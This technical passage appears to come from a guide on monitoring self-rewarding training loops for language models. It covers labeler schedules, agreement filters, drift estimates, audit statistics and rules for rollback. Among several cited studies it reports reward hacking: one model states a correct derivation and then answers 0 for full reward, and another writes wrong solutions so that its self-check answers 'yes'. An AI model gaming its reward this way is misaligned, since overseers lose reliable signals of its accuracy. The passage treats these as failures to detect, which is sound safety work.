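When the labeler was always the latest model, responses exceeded 8,000 tokens by step 10 and reached about 17,000 by step 14. Copying the model every 50 steps worked best in the short training run, but training collapsed at step 189 of the long one. Guo and colleagues explain that a copy made on a fixed schedule may be made while the model is drifting. The labeler then reinforces the drift, and there is no older copy to correct it.

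They conclude that keeping the labeler completely frozen between copies matters more than its average age, because the averaged labeler had the same average age as the one copied every 50 steps. The evidence is thin because only the copy at step 50 can affect the result of a 100-step run, since the next one comes at the end. Accuracy also showed no clear trend across copying intervals of 3 to 20 steps.

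The most successful schedule made just three copies in 300 steps. It made a copy only when a minimum time had passed since the last one, the average reward was higher than at that copy, and no responses were unusually long compared with the average. With the same settings, it also had the best final score on biology, physics and tool use. A developer should use such a check only if the reward tracks correctness. In a majority-vote loop, the reward jumps during a collapse, so a collapsing model would pass the reward check.

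Yin, Zhao and colleagues found the opposite of Guo and colleagues in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026). They trained Qwen models on mathematics with a labeler that saw verified solutions. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four competitions rose from 19.5% to 48.0% with a frozen labeler and to 65.8% with one replaced at every step. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 25.3% with the frozen labeler and 60.0% with the replaced one. They report that replacing the labeler at every step also beat averaging and periodic copying.

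Their explanation is that the frozen labeler couldn't teach the model to recover from mistakes. The labeler gave a 94.5% probability to stopping at the end of wrong responses. Where a response began to reconsider, it gave only a 22% probability to the word that did so, such as "Wait". In a run with a moving labeler, the probability of stopping fell from 90% to 41%, and the probability of such words rose from 33% to 77%.

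Much of this improvement probably came from abilities the model already had. Yin and colleagues trained and tested it with its long "thinking" mode off, but the original 8-billion-parameter model already scored 62.1% with that mode on.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that a moving labeler made the harm from self-distillation worse. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasons at length. On 100 problems, its responses averaged about 13,000 tokens and 183 expressions of uncertainty, such as "wait" or "maybe". With a full solution in the prompt, these averages fell to about 1,900 tokens and 9 expressions. Self-distillation trained the model to copy this confident style, even though it would have to work without the solution. With a fixed labeler, accuracy on one competition dropped by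 about 40%. With a moving-average labeler updated at a rate of 0.05, responses shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further.

A simple calculation explains part of the disagreement. Suppose the extra information shifts the labeler's behaviour by c. A frozen labeler can then shift the trained model by c in total. If the developer replaces the labeler after every round, the shift is c per round. A labeler averaged at a rate of 0.05 moves by 0.05c per round, or 5c in 100 rounds. Updating the labeler therefore amplifies the shift, whether or not the shift is useful.

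In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model shifted towards short, confident answers, which harmed it because it relied on checking its work. The model in Yin and colleagues' experiment stopped too early and benefited from reflecting more. In Guo and colleagues' runs, the constantly updated labeler produced ever longer responses to chemistry questions. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) also reports relative accuracy losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length.

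The starting model doesn't fully explain why the results differ. Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with thinking switched off and a frozen labeler, and its accuracy on one competition fell from 25% to 23%. Yin and colleagues started from the same model in the same mode, and their frozen labeler more than doubled its average accuracy. They presented the solution as if the labeler had written it. With a moving labeler, this scored 9.8 points higher than putting the solution in the user's prompt. The training loss also matters. With the type of loss that Guo and colleagues used, Yin and colleagues' method reached only 18.0%, below its starting point.

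None of this supports constantly updating the labeler in a closed loop. A verified solution gives the labeler new outside information for each problem, while a reward model that labels its own data can only amplify its existing judgement.

### Agreement between copies as a filter

A developer can also keep only the self-labels that two copies of the model agree on. This helps less when the copies make the same mistakes. In the table below, each copy is wrong on 20% of pairs. Some of these mistakes come from a bias that both copies share, and the others occur independently.

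| Pairs both copies get wrong because of a shared bias | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 6% |
| 10% | 82% | 14% |
| 15% | 91% | 17% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

When the copies make mostly the same mistakes, they agree more often, but filtering by agreement removes few of those mistakes. High agreement can therefore mean that the labels are reliable or that the copies are nearly identical.

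Successive models in a loop can't check each other well, because one is trained from the other. CREAM, a self-rewarding method that Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses their agreement to soften the labels. It measures how similarly the current and previous models rank the same responses. If the agreement is 0.9, training gives the preferred order a weight of 0.9 and the reverse order a weight of 0.1. Like label smoothing, this limits the margin, to about 2.2 at an agreement of 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. The method therefore restrains the loop most while successive models disagree, and the restraint disappears as the loop converges, whether or not the models are right.

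Rephrasing the prompt can reveal mistakes that depend on its wording, but a preference for long responses usually persists across phrasings. Wang and colleagues' comparison of voting methods included Self-Harmony, which checks whether answers agree across transformed versions of a question. Compared with ordinary voting, Self-Harmony raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 points on the three Qwen models but lowered it by 2 points on Llama.

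Choosing labels by agreement can also discard correct answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) observes that on complex problems the correct solution is often in the minority. Its method, SR-TTRL, has the model summarize one solution for each distinct answer and then choose between them. This could select a rare correct answer, but the same model may repeat its mistake when it chooses. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the method's average accuracy was within 0.4 points of ordinary voting on all four models.

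Having two copies label data for each other doesn't remove an error they share. In a linear loop with gain g, a shared deviation is still multiplied by g each round. Training both copies on the average of their labels has the same effect on a shared deviation and also removes the differences between the copies. If both fit the same data completely, they become identical after one round, and comparing them no longer reveals errors.

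A more independent check requires a model trained on different data, such as the separate reward model that Liu and colleagues trained only on human "gold" labels. The two models can still share a bias if their annotators had it.

A developer can measure how often two copies are wrong on the same pairs by testing them on a random sample of human-labeled pairs. If each copy is wrong on 20% of 500 pairs and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 20 pairs. If a shared bias makes both wrong on 15% of the pairs and their other mistakes are independent, the expected number is about 76. Reading those pairs may reveal what the mistakes have in common, unless the people who labeled them share the bias.

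## Monitor the loop and decide when to stop

The theory covers simplified models, so a developer also has to watch the real loop as it runs. It takes almost no effort to measure how much the model is changing, but the developer needs outside labels to tell whether it is getting better.

### Measure how far the scores move

Before the first round, set aside a few hundred pairs of responses as a probe set and never train on them. After each round, score these responses and subtract each prompt's average score, because all the scores for a prompt can shift by the same amount without changing any ranking. Then compute the root-mean-square change in these centred scores since the previous round.

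Suppose the changes in three successive rounds are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.225. Each is 0.75 times the one before, which suggests a gain of about 0.75. If the pattern continues, the movement still to come is

0.225 × 0.75 / (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.68.

This estimates how far the loop is from its fixed point, but it doesn't show whether the fixed point is right. In the one-parameter ridge example with 10% of the weight on outside labels, the first two steps are 0.074 and 0.061. The estimate from these steps correctly puts the fixed point at 0.5, but the unpenalized fit to the outside labels is 1.

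The estimate can also miss a direction in which the scores converge slowly. Suppose that in the first round the scores move by 0.40 in a direction with gain 0.5 and by 0.02 in one with gain 0.98. After three rounds, the combined ratio is about 0.51 and the formula predicts 0.10 of further movement, but the scores will move by another 0.94 in the slow direction alone. Computing the ratio separately for groups of pairs, such as those with large and small differences in length, makes such a direction easier to find.

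It is safest to extrapolate only when the ratio of successive steps has been steady for several rounds. In the map that adds 1/x to x, the steps from x = 1 are 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.34. Their ratios rise towards 1, and x never settles. In the three-vote loop, a 55% preference moves by a larger amount each round for six rounds, then slows only because it is close to 100%.

A steady ratio near 1 suggests drift, but a settled loop with noisy training gives the same ratio. Comparing the current model with much older ones can tell the two apart. The table shows the typical distance between two models, in multiples of the random error that one round adds.

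| Rounds apart | Settled loop, gain 0.75 | Drifting loop, gain 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.08 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 2.14 | 10.0 |

### Audit with labels that never enter training

For an audit, the developer sets aside outside labels and keeps them out of training and filtering. Suppose each check uses 1,000 freshly labeled pairs and accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. The standard error of the difference is

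√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points, so the fall is 2.7 standard errors. With 200 labels per check, it is only 1.2. If the developer reacts to any fall of at least 2 standard errors, the larger audit detects a true 5-point fall about 75% of the time and the smaller one about 21%.

Comparing two models is more precise when both score the same pairs, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this whenever practical. Some pairs are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels when one model's results are subtracted from the other's. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) writes the variance of the difference between models A and B as Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), which shrinks as their results become more correlated.

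Suppose the new model gets 80 of 1,000 pairs wrong that the old one got right, and 30 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy again falls by 5 points, but the standard error is now √((0.11 − 0.05²) / 1,000), or 1.0 point, so the fall is 4.8 standard errors. With 200 re-scored pairs and the same proportions, the fall is 2.2 standard errors. Re-scoring the same 200 pairs is therefore almost as informative here as labeling 1,000 new ones at every check.

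Old pairs gradually become less relevant, though, because the policy writes new kinds of responses as it changes. Each audit should include some of these new responses with fresh labels. If the loop trains a policy on questions with known answers, the developer can keep the questions and collect new responses.

Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Over 20 independent checks, a healthy loop has a 37% chance of showing at least one apparent fall of 2 standard errors or more, but only a 3% chance if the threshold is 3. The calculated standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models understate standard errors by 40% to 60%. If the true standard error is twice the calculated one, an apparent fall of 2.7 standard errors is actually about 1.3 standard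 errors. The paper resamples whole questions, because several paraphrases of one question are not independent evidence. It also compares two samples from the same model to check that the test finds no difference.

Finding no significant fall in accuracy does not prove stability. If accuracy is 80% in two audits with 200 fresh labels each, the 95% interval for the change is still about ±8 points. A developer who wants to show stability should decide beforehand how large a fall is acceptable, say 2 points, and check that the whole interval lies within that limit. If 1,000 pairs are re-scored, and 30 change from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the interval is ±1.5 points, which is within the limit.

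Audits should cover the training task itself. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after a majority-vote loop collapsed on mathematics, the model scored about as well as before on programming and general knowledge. It had learned to put a wrong but consistent answer in the final-answer box, which the other tests don't use. Collapses caused by rewards for confidence did spread to other tasks, because the model repeated itself on all of them.

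### Look for rising reward and falling accuracy

The clearest sign of failure is that the reward the loop generates rises while audited accuracy falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this in a model that answered questions about its own solutions, such as whether they were correct. Late in training, it produced wrong solutions that led it to answer "yes". Showing the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the training prompts prevented the collapse.

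Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two responses from step 846 of a majority-vote loop, one to a question about the amount of sucrose in a solution and the other to a question about the top speed of a wheel. In both, the model derives the right result, then gives 0 as its final answer and earns full reward.

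Some warning signs need no labels, but each of them can have a harmless cause:

| Signal | Failure it can reveal | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More prompts get the same final answer | One answer to every question | Many of the questions have that answer |
| Fewer different answers to each prompt | Growing certainty in a wrong answer | The model has learned the right answer |
| Average length changes sharply | Very short or endless responses | The new prompts need less or more text |
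| More repeated phrases | Padding with predictable text | Lists, tables or code |

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that metrics the loop already tracks can reveal a collapsing range of outputs, but another kind of failure can be detected only by criteria from outside the loop. A preference for longer responses can be this second kind of failure, because the responses may remain varied and fluent while the scores move further from human judgement.

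Changes in behaviour sometimes give a short warning of collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that an agent began taking more turns per task about 15 steps before its reward collapsed. It suggests intervening when turns per task exceed about 1.5 times their normal level, though it calls this threshold a rule of thumb.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested a warning rule on agents that earned part of their reward by predicting what they would observe next. In the collapsed runs on household tasks, the agents predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. The rule combined falling entropy, prediction accuracy of at least 95% and responses near the maximum length. It detected three collapses not used to design it, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and gave at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. Nothing Wang tried restored a collapsed policy. These rewards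 are not self-labels, so the thresholds may not carry over, but the short warning times are a good reason to record easily computed signals at every step.

### Measure which way the rewards are wrong

An audit of a self-rewarding loop can also show how its rewards go wrong. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, define three measures:

- Reward noise is the average absolute difference between the reward a response received and the reward it would get from the true answer.
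- Policy–reward coupling is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the reward received and the one the policy would have given using only its own responses.
- Skew is the total missing reward for right answers divided by the total undeserved reward for wrong ones, minus the value expected if errors were equally likely for both. A negative value means too much undeserved reward.

Suppose a model answers two questions 16 times each, and the majority vote sets the reward. On the first question, 12 answers are right, so every response gets the correct reward. On the second, 10 responses share a wrong answer, 4 are right and 2 give another wrong answer, so the vote wrongly rewards 10 responses and wrongly denies reward to 4. Reward noise is therefore 14/32, or 0.44. Coupling is 1, as it always is when a policy's own vote sets the reward. The ratio of missing to undeserved rewards is 4/10,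 or 0.4. Half of all 32 answers are right, so the ratio would be 1 if errors were equally likely on right and wrong answers, and the skew is −0.6.

Tan and colleagues write the skew formula for a single question, but a majority vote on one question can never give a negative skew, so the developer should pool many questions, as in this example. Coupling can be measured without true answers, unlike noise and skew. It is informative mainly when another model helps set the reward, because it then shows how independent the reward still is.

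To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, using rewards that they computed from the true answers and then corrupted in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. Stronger coupling amplified both correct and incorrect updates. At the same level of noise, undeserved rewards did more harm than missing ones, because they reinforced wrong answers, while missing rewards only weakened the reinforcement of right ones. A developer who can audit only some responses should therefore start with those that earned a high reward.

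In a larger experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The table shows results averaged over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy of one answer | At least one of eight answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own judgement | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Votes pooled from two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |
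| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Majority voting made single answers more accurate but reduced the range of problems the model could solve in eight attempts. Tracking both numbers in an audit shows whether the model has lost solutions it could previously find, even as its single answers improve.

### Use the collapse step to compare starting models

In their 2026 study of majority-vote training, He and colleagues used collapse to estimate how well a model is likely to respond to reinforcement learning. They define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses for which the vote gives the same reward as the true answer would.

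A developer who used this marker as a stopping rule would stop far too late, because at 1% the loop already rewards or penalizes almost every response incorrectly.

Seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer generally gained more on a mathematics competition when He and colleagues trained them with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between a model's success rate in 256 attempts and in one. Finding the collapse steps for all seven models took about 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training with true answers.

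The evidence is limited to seven models and one competition. The models also fall into an early group and a late group, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between the groups. The developer needs true answers to the test questions, because the formula He and colleagues give for reward accuracy uses them. They list the test as requiring no true answers, but that is correct only for the training reward.

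The step at which a model collapses depends heavily on the training settings. He and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed within 20 steps when each update used one question, but lasted about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings they found. The ranking of the models changed little between settings, so developers can use the test to choose a starting model, but not to predict how long a particular run will remain safe.

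### Set rules for stopping and rolling back

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) suggests how quickly a developer may have to react. Lin trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems, in chains of ten campaigns with 20 steps each. The reward came from running the programs, but this outside check did not prevent collapse. In a longer run with the larger model, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and was near zero by step 200.

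In the larger model's chains, a single step accounted for an average of 78% of the drop from a campaign's peak to its end. A rule that waits for three declines in a row would usually act after most of the damage, so its value depends on having saved the earlier model. Lin tested a rule that started each campaign from the previous campaign's best checkpoint and ended it three steps after the point where the previous one peaked.

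| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Chains | Average final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reinforcement learning | 5 | 11.8% |
| The same with rollback and early stopping | 3 | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% |
| GRPO with rollback and early stopping | 3 | 17.0% |

In the last row, one chain was still at 33% to 34% in campaigns eight and nine, then fell to 0% in the tenth. The other two ended about 3 to 4 points above matching chains without the rule.

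None of the four averages improves on the 25% Lin reports for the untrained model. But the measurements are hard to reconcile. After five campaigns of simple reinforcement learning, the models averaged 12% on one held-out set and 42% on another, whereas a larger untrained model scored 38% and 34% on the same two sets.

Lin also restarted training from the long run's peak checkpoint and from a collapsed one. After 20 more steps, accuracy was 81% from the peak checkpoint and 0% from the collapsed one. But accuracy averaged over those 20 steps was 27% and 24%, respectively, so the final-step results make the evidence for rolling back look stronger than it is.

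Taken together, these results support the following rules, though the thresholds are only reasonable starting points:

1. Before the first round, fix the maximum number of rounds, the audit schedule and the largest acceptable fall in accuracy. Save the model, the labeler, the optimizer's state and the self-labels every round. When training a policy, save a checkpoint every few steps.
2. Pause and run an audit when a cheap signal changes abruptly, for instance if the most common final answer doubles its share across prompts or the average length changes by half.
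3. Roll back if audited accuracy falls by 3 standard errors, or by 2 in two successive audits with fresh labels. Compare with a fixed earlier model as well as the previous one, because a loss of half a point per round may never look significant from one round to the next.
4. Return to the last model that passed an audit before the first warning, and restore its labeler. Delete the self-labels made since then, or the restarted loop will learn from them.
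5. Change something before restarting, such as the kind of self-label or the number of outside labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* notes that early stopping can avoid a collapse without removing the weakness behind it.
6. Stop when the estimated remaining movement is negligible or several audits in a row show no useful gain. Further rounds would then add risk for little benefit.
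7. Test the chosen model once on outside labels that played no part in these decisions. If ten equally good checkpoints with 80% accuracy each face a different sample of 1,000 pairs, the best one will appear about 2 points better than it is.

### Questions to ask about a claim of stability

The first thing to check in a published claim is how many rounds or steps the loop ran and how many times it went through its data. Lin's chain failed in its tenth campaign after nine good ones. Wang and colleagues report "stable learning dynamics and low variance across random seeds" in their comparison of voting methods, but their runs went through the data only once, so they provide little evidence about late collapse.

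A majority-vote loop that is stable on a small set of problems can collapse on a larger one, so the amount of data the loop used also matters. With more than one dataset or base model, the worst result is worth checking as well as the average.

Results from only a few random seeds can be misleading. With three seeds, Lin at first found a 14.1-point advantage for a system that used records of earlier campaigns to manage later ones, but with five seeds the advantage was only about 2 points. Detecting rare collapses takes even more runs. If none of five independent runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 runs without a collapse, that upper limit is about 10%.

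The last check is to find every place where outside labels entered the loop. A loop that trains without them may still depend on them to choose the checkpoint, tune the settings or filter the questions. Choosing checkpoints with known answers, as Wang and colleagues did, is a sensible safeguard, but a developer without such answers can't expect the same results. The paper should also report what happened after the selected checkpoint, because a loop that improves for 300 steps and then collapses is useful only to someone who can tell when to stop.
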